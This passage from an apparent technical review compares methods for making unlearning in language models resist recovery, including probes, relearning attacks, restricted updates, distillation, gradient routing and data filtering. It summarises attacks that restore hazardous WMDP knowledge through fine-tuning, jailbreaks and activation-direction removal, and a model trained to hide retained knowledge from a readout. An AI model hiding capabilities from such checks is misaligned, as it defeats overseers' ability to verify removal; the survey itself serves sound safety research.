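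Dingeto describes the result for Zephyr with NPO as a partial drop. In another Gemma model, RMU targeted only cybersecurity. Accuracy fell to 0.34 in cybersecurity and fell less in biology (from 0.91 to 0.68) and chemistry (from 0.76 to 0.51). The effect is strongest on the target subject, but a disturbance triggered by that subject would produce the same pattern.

Reisizadeh and colleagues start from the mathematical fact that a language model's final hidden state can hold information that has no effect on its output. The model computes its token scores as WR + b, where R is the final hidden state (a list of activations), W is a matrix and b is a list of constants. It then turns the scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 if the right year is 1948 and −1 if it is 1949, and W adds five times this number to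 every token's score. The number then has no effect on any probability, although anyone who can read the hidden state can tell the year from it.

Their theorem generalises this example. It gives an upper bound on the information that reaches the output, which depends on W, and a lower bound on the information in the hidden state, which depends on the earlier layers. The upper bound can be zero while the lower bound is high. This proves that the hidden state can hold information that the output does not reveal, but not that this happens in any actual model. The upper bound also concerns what the output reveals to somebody who already has the prompt, while the lower bound does not take the prompt as given. A question normally has one right answer, so a hidden state that only identifies the question would satisfy the lower bound, even in a model that never learned the answer.

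The evidence about actual models comes from probes that generate text. For each layer, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a copy of the model's last step to produce the right answers from that layer's hidden states. They trained each probe on part of the forget set and tested it on the rest. In one test on news articles, the right answer was 2005. Models treated with NPO and SimNPO answered 2004 and 2000, but probes a few layers before the end of both models produced 2005. Across several methods and three benchmarks, the probes recovered substantial information. They also recovered it from models treated with RMU, which had looked robust under linear probes such as those Li and colleagues used when they introduced the method. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that multiple-choice probes are too easy to defeat, because a method only has to change the ranking of a few candidates at one position.

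### Three meanings of forgetting

Much of the disagreement is about what "erasure" means. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back without a change to the weights, and accepts that light fine-tuning may restore some of it. Reisizadeh and colleagues require that nobody can recover it from the hidden states. Relearning tests apply a third standard, which is whether the knowledge stays gone after further training. A model treated with RMU can meet Dingeto's definition and fail this third standard, and the experiment in which training on Wikipedia articles restored its biology score suggests that it does fail.

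But whether a model meets Dingeto's own standard depends on how hard someone has looked for a prompt. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al.) found that jailbreaks previously reported as ineffective against unlearning can work when applied carefully. *Leak@k* reports that with almost all existing methods, forgotten answers reappear even without a specially designed prompt when the model samples its output repeatedly instead of always choosing the most probable token.

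Łucki et al. also recovered most hazardous abilities from models treated with RMU by removing particular directions from their activations. This method falls between the definitions because it uses no prompt or trigger and does not have to change the weights. In *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, however, removing the direction associated with refusal from a model treated with a variant of RMU did not restore its WMDP biology score. The confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. Hidden refusal is therefore an unlikely explanation for that model's low score, but a different disturbance could still be responsible. The other models were unsuitable for the test, several of them because unlearning had damaged them too badly.

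The studies also disagree partly about facts. Shone and Dunlap found that models treated with NPO seem to compute the right answer in their middle layers, where Dingeto's readout normally works best. Yet after NPO, that readout in Qwen fell almost to its level on unknown questions. The studies used different versions and subjects, and Dingeto acknowledges that the public versions tested had forgotten more than they should. NPO may therefore suppress an answer in the late layers of one model and disrupt it in earlier layers of another, depending on how far the unlearning went. Running both measurements on the same models would show whether the results conflict.

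### What a readout of hidden states can prove

A readout can miss an answer that the model still holds. Dingeto's basic version found the right answer in only 38.9% of cases in a Gemma-3 model that was hiding it. A few very large activations dominated the calculation, and rescaling the activations raised the figure to 73.5% without changing the model. RMU is designed to create very large activations on the target subject. Dingeto's additional statistical check on RMU used the version without rescaling, so its low result is weaker evidence of erasure than it appears, even though a positive control in the same check scored 0.75.

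Dingeto also trained a model to defeat the readout. The model kept its ability, scoring 0.71 when given its trigger, while the readout fell to its level on unknown questions. This shows that the readout can miss knowledge a model still has, so Dingeto limits the method to models not trained to evade it. RMU was not designed to evade the readout, but its loss changes the kind of activity that the readout measures, so the same limit may apply to RMU.

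A successful readout has a different weakness, because the probe may have learned the answers itself. For LLaMA2-7B, the probe that Reisizadeh and colleagues trained at each layer has about 131 million trainable parameters. Testing it on held-out questions prevents it from scoring well by memorising answers, but it can still learn from related questions. If it trains on some questions about a TOFU author and is tested on others about the same author, it may guess the answers from the author's country or genre. The surest comparison is to train the same probe on a model that never learned the forget set. Any extra accuracy on the unlearned model would then have to come from what that model had kept.

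Even then, the model might not use the information. Dingeto tested this by adding the direction w to the activations at a wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B then chose that answer in 18.9% of cases, compared with 0.5% with random directions. The model evidently uses w to some extent, but Dingeto does not claim that the model needs it.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also turned their probes into an unlearning method, PARS, which trains the model so that probes at several layers can't recover the answers. On TOFU, it reduced output leakage to zero by their main measure. But once developers have trained a model against a probe, it is no longer independent evidence that the knowledge is gone when that kind of probe fails. The results after fine-tuning are more informative. On the news benchmark, a model treated with PARS recalled 61% less of the articles' exact wording after relearning than one treated with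 SAM, a method designed to resist relearning, but its knowledge of their content was only 19% lower.

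## Making later removal harder to undo: restricted updates and distillation

Developers can try to make removal survive further training by controlling how unlearning changes the weights. One way is to restrict each unlearning step so that it damages the target behaviour and little else. Another is distillation, which trains a new or partly randomised network to copy the outputs of a model that has already been through unlearning. Both can be applied after a model's original training is finished.

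### Changing a weight only where two gradients agree

Many unlearning methods damage other abilities and then train on the retain set to repair them. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, tried to prevent the damage instead. They compute two gradients for each weight. The unlearning gradient, g_u, belongs to a loss that falls as the model gets worse at predicting the forget set. The retaining gradient, g_r, belongs to the ordinary loss on the retain set. Their rule, disruption masking, is

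new w = w − s × g_u if g_u and g_r have the same sign

new w = w otherwise

where s is the step size. Where the signs agree, one small change lowers both losses. Where they differ, any change that helps forgetting harms other performance. The table works through three weights with invented gradients and a step size of 0.1. The effect on each loss is roughly the gradient times the change in the weight.

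| Weight | g_u | g_r | Change without the mask | Effect on unlearning loss | Effect on retain loss | With the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.06 | −0.036 | −0.012 | Same change |
| B | −0.8 | 0.5 | +0.08 | −0.064 | +0.040 | No change |
| C | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.03 | −0.009 | −0.003 | Same change |

Without the mask, the step lowers the unlearning loss by 0.109 and raises the retain loss by 0.025. With the mask, it lowers the unlearning loss by only 0.045 but also lowers the retain loss by 0.015. Each masked step produces less than half as much forgetting, but the developer can take many more steps before the model deteriorates.

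MUDMAN combines this mask with two other techniques. It repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the retaining gradient on a batch of retain-set text, add it to a running average, and use that average to take a small step that lowers the retain loss.
2. Train a separate copy of the model, the adversary, to do well on the forget set.
3. Compute the unlearning gradient on the adversary and divide it by its overall length.
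4. Set it to zero for every weight where its sign differs from that of the running average.
5. Apply the rest to the main model.

From time to time, the method replaces the adversary with a fresh copy of the main model. Sondej and colleagues suggest that the adversary helps because ordinary unlearning makes the components behind an ability dormant. Their gradients then vanish, as they did for the two redundant units in the pruning example, so training can't weaken these components further. Training the adversary on the forget set reactivates them. Dividing the gradient by its length keeps the steps from shrinking late in unlearning, when gradients become small.

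The two signs agree for about half of the weights, so the mask is far less restrictive than the pruning masks that selected 0.001% of a chat model's weights. When the researchers instead tuned the share of weights that could change, about half also worked best.

The MUDMAN paper reports tests on models with 14 million to about 1 billion weights, removing either the ability to write Python code or knowledge of biology. It reports that MUDMAN beat TAR, the earlier method designed to resist fine-tuning, by 40% after the same amount of relearning. Disruption masking accounted for most of that gain. Normalising the gradient also helped in the smallest model, where the loss on Python after relearning was 8.51 with normalisation and 4.80 without it.

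Sondej and colleagues chose this test and adapted TAR to it by leaving out its first stage and fitting the rest into their own training loop. They also tuned each method's settings to do well after the same relearning stage they used to compare the methods. Relearning used the forget set itself, and they acknowledge that they would need Deeb and Roger's test to tell whether the knowledge is gone.

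One reader of the team's progress report, *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, found the drop in WMDP accuracy surprisingly weak and argued that methods trained against a simulated attacker tend to do poorly against other kinds of attack. The team agreed that the drop was underwhelming and blamed a lack of selectivity and the small overlap between their biology texts and the WMDP questions.

### Removing the directions that many facts share

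Designing a more selective method requires knowing what ordinary unlearning damages. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, computed the weight changes that would make a model forget that the capital of France is Paris. These were 84% similar to the changes that would make it forget that the capital of Spain is Madrid. Unlearning can make "Paris" less likely by removing the link between France and Paris, but also by damaging the model's representation of the word "capital". Fine-tuning on other text about capitals repairs the second kind of damage, which also restores the answer "Paris".

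This would explain why training on harmless biology papers restored WMDP scores in earlier experiments. Sondej and Yang also found that forgetting achieved before the retain loss had risen by 0.1% persisted through fine-tuning, while forgetting achieved later was usually reversible.

Masks on single weights prevent only part of this shared damage. The change to a weight matrix is the outer product of the incoming activations and the gradients at the output. If one incoming activation is large for every sentence about capitals, all the weights that use it shift together, and a mask based on a few retain examples will miss some of them. In the France example, a mask on single weights left the damage to the Spain fact at 33% of the intended effect, while masking whole rows and columns reduced it to 5%.

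CIR removes what the sentences have in common from each of the two lists before multiplying them. Suppose a layer's activations are (2, 1, 0) for the sentence about France and (2, 0, 1) for the one about Spain. The first number represents what the sentences share. An ordinary update for France changes the weights in proportion to (2, 1, 0), so its effect is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 on France and 2 × 2 = 4 on Spain. Removing the shared direction leaves (0, 1, 0), which has an effect of 1 on France and none on Spain. The developer can take larger steps to make up for the smaller effect on France.

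With a as the list of activations, the full calculation is

a′ = a − (a · m) × m

cleaned a = a′ − sum over i of (a′ · vᵢ) × vᵢ

where m is the average activation, scaled to length 1, and the vᵢ are principal components, the directions along which activations vary most from text to text. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients. They calculated the components from the forget set itself, on the assumption that whatever many texts share is irrelevant. But when every text concerns one dangerous subject, part of what they share is the subject. CIR may therefore be better suited to removing particular facts than a general understanding of the subject.

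The researchers tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with selected WMDP questions. Following Deeb and Roger, they fine-tuned the treated model on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%. They stopped CIR once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but let it rise by 3% for the comparison methods, because none of those had lowered accuracy by more than one point within the tighter limit. Even so, CIR lowered accuracy after fine-tuning 80 times as much as the best alternative in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity.

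These ratios are large because the alternatives barely lowered accuracy. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so the best alternative in biology lowered it by at most 1.25 points. Sondej and Yang chose the questions, the limits and the comparison methods, and a later study by another team is more informative about CIR.

### Why changes in shared directions are the first to go

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, posted in May, measured which directions unlearning changes and which of those changes fine-tuning reverses. They calculated the principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and the rest, the minor components, for very little. For each component v, they computed

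recovery = ((h_u − h_r) · v) / ((h_u − h_o) · v)

where h_o, h_u and h_r are the activations in the original model, after unlearning and after relearning. If unlearning moves the activity along v from 10 to 2 and relearning brings it back to 9, recovery is 7/8.

Standard unlearning changed mainly the dominant components, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed much less of the change in minor components. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of training, in which recovery along a component is approximately

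1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

where σ² is the component's variance, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Many examples push a dominant component in the same direction, so it recovers quickly. If c × T is 3, a component with variance 1 recovers by 95% and one with variance 0.01 by 3%. With ten times as many steps, the second recovers by 26%, so on this formula alone changing minor components delays relearning but does not prevent it. Xiao and colleagues add that the gradients along minor components tend to cancel out across examples, which would keep an attacker from reconstructing them even with unlimited steps. The analysis treats training as linear and assumes that the attacker's text has the same dominant components as the forget set.

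Their method, MCU (minor component unlearning), removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, whereas CIR removes them later, when calculating the weight update. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after fine-tuning on other facts from the same set. The base method uses the same loss that Sondej and Yang used with CIR, which trains the outputs of neuron blocks to stop resembling their original values.

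| | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0 | 57.6 | 68.4 |
| Base method | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.3 → 55.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| With MCU | 29.1 → 57.5 | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| With CIR | 22.1 → 29.7 | 20.2 → 37.2 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| With CIR and MCU | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 31.6 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

CIR makes unlearning harder to reverse, even when another team tests it. In cybersecurity, the attacked model had 94% of the original model's advantage over guessing with the base method alone, 37% with CIR alone, and 20% with both. With CIR added to this base method, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, always stayed within 1.3 points of the original. With CIR and RMU, it fell by 8 points in the test on years. The researchers did not fine-tune a model that had never known the facts, so some of the remaining advantage could come from easy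 questions. Sondej and Yang had found that the right answer was the longest option in 52% of the cybersecurity questions on which fine-tuning raised accuracy.

MCU did little by itself, so a loss that targets minor components is evidently not enough. Xiao and colleagues measure MCU's benefit by how much accuracy rises during the attack, which overstates what it adds to CIR. In cybersecurity, accuracy rose 17.0 points with CIR alone and 5.7 points with CIR and MCU combined, but CIR alone started at 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The first five points of its rise need not reflect any recovered knowledge.

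A comparison that removed the same number of directions from the loss in different ways gives the theory better support. In cybersecurity, accuracy after the attack was 31.6% when the researchers removed the dominant components, 36.9% when they removed components from the middle of the ranking and 37.6% when they removed random directions. But the method can be sensitive to its settings. In biology, accuracy after the attack was 36.7% when they removed two directions and 24.3% when they removed four.

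### Neurons that learn to block the answer

Damage to shared knowledge is one explanation for easy recovery. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, September 2025) proposes another, that unlearning trains some existing neurons to block the answer and leaves intact the neurons that produce it. The paper calls the blocking neurons spurious unlearning neurons.

Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the score of the right answer. Unlearning could reduce that contribution to 0, or it could train a second neuron to subtract 3. Both changes produce the same score, but if unlearning added the subtracting neuron, any later training that disturbs that neuron brings the answer back.

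To distinguish the two cases, Yang and colleagues estimated each neuron's influence as

influence = h × ∂P/∂h

where h is the neuron's activation and P the probability of the answer to be forgotten. Positive influence supports the answer and negative influence opposes it. Removal should show up mainly as a loss of positive influence. In Llama-3.2-3B, most of the unlearning methods instead produced a larger growth in negative influence. The blocking neurons appeared mainly in the parts of attention heads that determine which earlier tokens a head attends to. This estimate has the same weaknesses as gradient scores for pruning.

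Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to an existing unlearning loss:

unlearning loss + λ × sum of |previous influence − current influence|

The sum covers only the weights that oppose the answer, and the method compares their influence before and after each training step. The penalty discourages changes that strengthen this opposition, so training has to weaken the weights that support the answer.

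Yang and colleagues designed two attacks to test this. One fine-tunes the model on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts and tests it on the rest. The other fine-tunes it on 1,000 ordinary instructions. The table shows the percentage of forgotten celebrity facts each model then got right. The researchers added their penalty to the gradient difference method.

| | Llama, 10% of facts | Llama, 30% | Llama, instructions | Qwen, 10% of facts | Qwen, 30% | Qwen, instructions |
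|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 42.9 | 23.3 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 42.1 | 46.7 | 23.8 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 23.3 | 47.9 | 18.2 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 29.4 | 13.0 |

The penalty made gradient difference considerably harder to reverse in both models, but in Llama, NPO did nearly as well without the penalty. The percentages are consistent with a forget set of only about 99 questions, so a gap of a few points may represent one or two questions.

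The low scores do not prove removal. Each question has three options, and the test counts only questions the model got wrong after unlearning. Fresh guesses would be right 33% of the time, so a score of 14% means the model mostly repeated its earlier wrong answers. On TOFU, after fine-tuning on 10% of the forget set, SSIUU scored 31.8 and gradient difference scored 45.4. SSIUU had no advantage after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions.

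### Masking updates that would create blockers

In September 2026 Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, replaced the penalty with a mask. Their method, FDCU, multiplies each weight's unlearning update by two factors:

1/(1 + 50f) and 1/(1 + 20h)

Here f measures how sensitive performance on the retain set is to the weight, based on squared gradients. The value h is 0 if the weight supports the answer to be forgotten and 1 if it opposes the answer or has no influence. A weight with f = 0.02 gets half of its ordinary update if it supports the answer and 1/42 if it opposes it. The paper says the second factor strictly prohibits new blockers, but with these settings that factor still lets about 5% of the update through.

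A weight counts as supporting the answer if it has the same sign as the gradient of the answer's log probability. Gradient ascent moves such a weight towards zero. It would move an opposing weight away from zero, but this factor nearly stops that update, so FDCU mostly lets weights shrink but not grow. Sondej and colleagues had tried allowing only updates that shrink weights and listed this among their failures. They noted that small weights need not mean an erased ability, since a network with random weights has no abilities. But they tested the rule on a very small model and mostly without the techniques they later found useful, so the two results do not directly conflict.

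The table shows Llama-3-8B's WMDP accuracy in percent before and after Li, Li and colleagues retrained it on a fifth of the forget set.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 37.6 → 52.4 | 35.4 → 59.6 |
| ELM | 32.2 → 41.2 | 27.2 → 38.5 |
| SSIUU | 33.5 → 35.2 | 33.2 → 35.6 |
| CIR | 32.4 → 33.4 | 27.9 → 27.1 |
| FDCU | 31.9 → 32.5 | 27.3 → 27.4 |

FDCU used CIR's loss in this experiment, and the two differ by less than a point after retraining. The attack was probably too weak to separate them, since it trained only small added matrices for three passes at a single learning rate. CIR's cybersecurity accuracy did not rise in this experiment, but it rose by 17 points under the stronger attack by Xiao and colleagues. Nobody seems to have tested FDCU under that stronger attack.

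A second experiment gives clearer evidence for the mask against blockers. Li, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to stop producing harmful answers and measured how often it refused harmful requests. Retraining lowered the refusal rate from 91.0% to 88.6% with both factors, but from 90.5% to 81.2% without the factor against blockers. The paper describes the retraining data as part of the forget set in one place and as benign in another, so it is unclear how hard this test was. A high refusal rate may also reflect suppression rather than removal.

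### Teaching a fresh network

Restricted updates still leave the developer with the old weights, which may retain some knowledge. Distillation can avoid this by training a second model, the student, to match the probabilities that the first model, the teacher, gives to every possible next token. Companies already use distillation to make smaller models that imitate larger ones.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began with an experiment that shows why the old weights are a problem. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained two students to copy the oracle's outputs on text in both languages, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both learned to match the oracle almost perfectly.

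When the researchers fine-tuned all three models on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle, while the student that started from random weights learned it at about the oracle's speed. The same happened with arithmetic models, where the ability to be removed was multiplication and division. So even a model with ideal outputs can keep a hidden ability in its weights. A student can match the teacher's outputs once the mechanism behind the old ability stops affecting its own, and after that nothing in the training pushes the mechanism to change further. A student with random weights has no such mechanism and learns only what the teacher's outputs convey.

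In practice, a developer has no oracle to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore used teachers treated with gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt, which trains a model to give every token the same probability on the forget set. Students that started from random weights were much harder to retrain than their teachers, and some relearned about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. That model also serves as the control for how quickly the material can be learned for the first time. They tried several learning rates for retraining and reported the one that worked best for the attacker.

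In these small models, the students that matched filtered training are therefore cases of removal, not just suppression.

### How much of the old model to keep

Starting from random weights means repeating much of the original training. Lee and colleagues looked for a cheaper compromise, UNDO, in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the teacher:

student's starting weight = (1 − α) × teacher's weight + α × β × N

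N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network. The setting α controls how much of the teacher's weight to discard, and β how much noise to add. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212. Most of this change comes from shrinking the weight, and in the experiments α mattered much more than β. With both set to 1, the student starts from random weights. Distillation then continues until the student regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or has made one pass over the original training data.

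The researchers measured robustness on a scale where 0 is no better than unlearning alone and 1 is as good as filtered training:

(UNDO − unlearning alone) / (filtered training − unlearning alone)

Each term is performance on the forget set after the relearning attack. If the loss on Korean after relearning were 4 with unlearning alone, 6 with filtered training and 5.5 with UNDO, the result would be 0.75.

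Raising α made the models more robust but lengthened distillation. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with compute, and even α = 0.2 gave a noticeable benefit. For arithmetic, raising α helped little until it reached about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of filtered training with 60% to 80% of the compute. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it. On both tasks, UNDO balanced retained ability and resistance to relearning better than the other methods tested, including two designed to resist fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues chose these tasks themselves, and removing what a small model learned from half its training data is quite different from removing a narrow subject from a large model.

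### Cost, lost ability and what a teacher passes on

The compute figures count training steps, but each distillation step also has to run the teacher, so the actual saving over filtered training is smaller. For a large model, even 60% of the original training would take far more compute than the brief fine-tuning that most unlearning methods need. A company that already plans to distill its model can apply unlearning first, with little extra compute. The MUDMAN team's progress report points out that selective unlearning would still be useful in that case, because any damage to the teacher's other abilities also harms the student.

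The student may also lose general ability. Lee and colleagues found this when they used UNDO to remove the knowledge tested by WMDP from Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion weights. Across seven kinds of attack, the knowledge was harder to restore by retraining than after MaxEnt or RMU alone. But the model's average MMLU score was 4.88% lower, and other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general ability. The researchers suspect they distilled for too short a time, on text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data. A company could use much more, but the researchers did not test whether that would close the gap.

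In that experiment α was 0.25 and β was 0, so the student started with every affected weight at three-quarters of its old value, with no noise added. Much of what was hidden in the teacher could have survived in the pattern of those weights without affecting any output. The argument that a student learns only from the teacher's outputs therefore applies fully only when the student starts from random weights.

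Even then, a teacher's outputs can contain information that its answers don't show. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher treated with RMU still got 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems right, compared with 1.3% for the one treated with MaxEnt, and its student was easier to retrain. A teacher that never gives the forbidden answer could also leak it through its probabilities. Shone and Dunlap found that many unlearned models gave the right answer a lower probability than before but still ranked it above the wrong ones. A student that copies all the teacher's probabilities would also copy that ranking.

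The signal would be weak, because the distillation loss gives little weight to tokens that the teacher considers very unlikely. MaxEnt should leak less than methods that only lower the probability of the right answer, since a teacher that gives every token the same probability has no ranking to pass on. But developers can train a teacher this way only on text they have identified as part of the forget set. The student can still learn related knowledge from other text if that knowledge affects the teacher's predictions there. The relearning tests would detect such a leak only if it made the chosen ability easier to recover, so they provide little evidence about other traits that a teacher might pass on.

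## Routing gradients during training so that a part can be deleted

Gradient routing starts before the original training, whereas pruning, restricted updates and distillation start from a model that has already learned the unwanted material. Developers reserve components for that material and mask gradients during training to keep it there, so they don't have to search the finished network for the parts to remove.

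*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. Improved versions followed in December 2025 and July 2026, so the original experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but the later work still relies on an effect those experiments revealed.

### Blocking a gradient without changing the output

Training computes gradients by backpropagation, which starts at the loss and works backwards through the network one operation at a time. The gradient at any point is the sum of what comes back along each path from that point to the loss. Gradient routing puts a weight α on each path:

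routed gradient at v = sum over u of α × (routed gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v

where u stands for each operation that uses v's output. Developers can choose different weights for different training examples, or even for single tokens. A weight of 1 gives ordinary training, 0 blocks the gradient, and a negative weight reverses the learning. The forward computation stays the same, so a component that can't learn from a text still helps to predict it.

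In practice, programmers use an operation called stop-gradient, which passes a value on unchanged but makes backpropagation treat it as a constant:

```
for each layer:
    a = layer(x)
    x = mask * a + (1 - mask) * stop_gradient(a)
```

The new x equals a for any mask, but the gradient flows back into the layer only where the mask is 1.

Suppose a model's output is w₁x + w₂x, where w₁ is an ordinary weight and w₂ is a weight reserved for deletion. Before training, w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0. A text on the forbidden subject has x = 1 and a correct output of 3. Both weights have the same gradient, so ordinary training raises each by 1. Deleting w₂ then leaves an output of 2, so the model keeps half of what it learned. If a mask blocks the gradient to w₁, training raises w₂ to 2 and leaves w₁ at 1. Deleting w₂ returns the output to 1, its value before training.

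### Expand, route, ablate

For language models, Cloud and colleagues used a procedure with three steps:

1. Expand: add new neurons to certain layers of an untrained model.
2. Route: train the model on all the data, but on chosen tokens in forget-set text, lower the learning rate of the original components in those layers, to zero or even below.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

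The researchers tested this on a model with 28 million weights, trained on short children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, a fifth of the total. When all these stories were labelled, data filtering remained the most effective method after relearning on 64 of them. Routing did only about as well as RMU, once the researchers had allowed for the general damage that routing caused. But when some of the labels were missing, routing beat even filtering, both before and after relearning. Routing also made the model perform worse on the other stories, increasingly so as more data was routed.

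A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion weights. The researchers routed just 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The table shows how much the loss rose above its original value.

| | WMDP biology texts | General web text |
|---|---|---|
| After deletion | +1.69 | +1.94 |
| After repair and relearning | +0.18 | +0.03 |

The deletion did more harm to general text than to biology. The effect became selective only after 32 steps of fine-tuning on general text, followed by retraining on two biology texts. The 0.18 rise in loss means that the model gave the correct token about 17% less probability, on average, than before, which seems modest for a result that Cloud and colleagues call striking. Loss still rose by 0.17 when they excluded the 20 routed tokens from the measurement, so routing a few words had evidently moved other knowledge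 of biology into the same neurons.

### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Their explanation is that routing some examples to the reserved part creates features there that are useful for a broader subject. These features also help predict related unlabelled text. This reduces the error on that text, which weakens the training signal for the rest of the network to learn it.

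The two-weight example shows how this could work. After routed training, w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 2. The model then trains on an unlabelled text on the same subject, again with x = 1 and a correct output of 3. No mask protects w₁, but the output is already correct, so both gradients are zero and w₁ stays at 1. A filtered model has no trained w₂, so training on the same text would push w₁ from 1 to 3. One missed text would therefore undo the filtering, while deleting w₂ from the routed model would still remove the subject.

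Absorption requires the reserved part to be active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, an earlier design in which forget-set and retain-set stories pass through separate neuron blocks. Unlabelled forest stories passed through the retain-set block, so that block learned them. Deleting the forget-set block removed the subject only when every forest story was labelled.

Developers can't fully control what the reserved part absorbs. In a model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento. Removing California by deleting that dimension would also have done some damage to these related tokens.

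### What data filtering achieves

If all the unwanted text were labelled, developers could leave it out of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They had a language model extract key terms from WMDP's biology forget set, then flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their stronger filter dropped all the flagged documents, 8.4% of the main training data. A weaker filter used a trained classifier in the last phase of training to put back flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

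They also corrected a weakness in the WMDP biology test, on which always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. In one version, they kept only questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. In a second version, they never showed the model the options together, and instead compared the probabilities it gave to each answer separately. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the second version.

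O'Brien and colleagues tested relearning for much longer than most unlearning research does. They fine-tuned the models on the biology forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, and the filtered models still substantially resisted relearning. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, although it quickly undid the effect of circuit-breaker retraining. Successful removal should produce this result, since the filtered models had never learned most of the material.

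Even so, the whole attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble collecting good training text, which would require expertise and money for truly dangerous material.

Filtering fails when the prompt contains the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because they could still read and reason about facts they hadn't learned. A search tool could therefore supply what filtering had left out. Adding the circuit-breaker method to a filtered model largely stopped it from using the abstract to answer, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned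 the model and supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with such a search tool could also use it without the model. They see a benefit for companies that keep their weights private, which could give trusted users a model connected to a database of sensitive research and give everyone else the same model without the database.

### Selective Gradient Masking

Filtering also depends on finding the unwanted text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* finds 98% of the hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. A developer must therefore discard much useful text or let some dangerous text through. They developed a version of gradient routing, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), to ease this trade-off.

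The original method blocked gradients at a neuron's activation. This stopped the neuron's input weights from learning, but its output weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream, still learned from the forbidden text. It also cut off the gradients that earlier layers would have received through that neuron, which disturbed learning in the rest of the network. SGTM instead computes every gradient normally, then sets those for the ordinary weights to zero just before the update. It reserves attention heads as well as neurons in every layer.

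| Training text | Weights used for prediction | Reserved weights | Ordinary weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forbidden | All | Learn | Frozen |
| Labelled as harmless | Ordinary only | Frozen | Learn |
| Unlabelled | All | Learn | Learn |

In the second row, the model trains on harmless text without the reserved weights, which prepares it for their deletion. The method depends on absorption in the third row.

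Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. Whenever any was unlabelled, SGTM left the model worse at Spanish than filtering or the original routing method did. With 1% unlabelled, the SGTM model came close to one trained without any Spanish. It was also worse at English than the filtered model, performing about as well as that model did 80% of the way through training.

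To measure how much Spanish had reached the ordinary weights, the researchers trained normal models on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish. They then calculated

leakage = Spanish tokens a normal model needs for the same loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens in SGTM training

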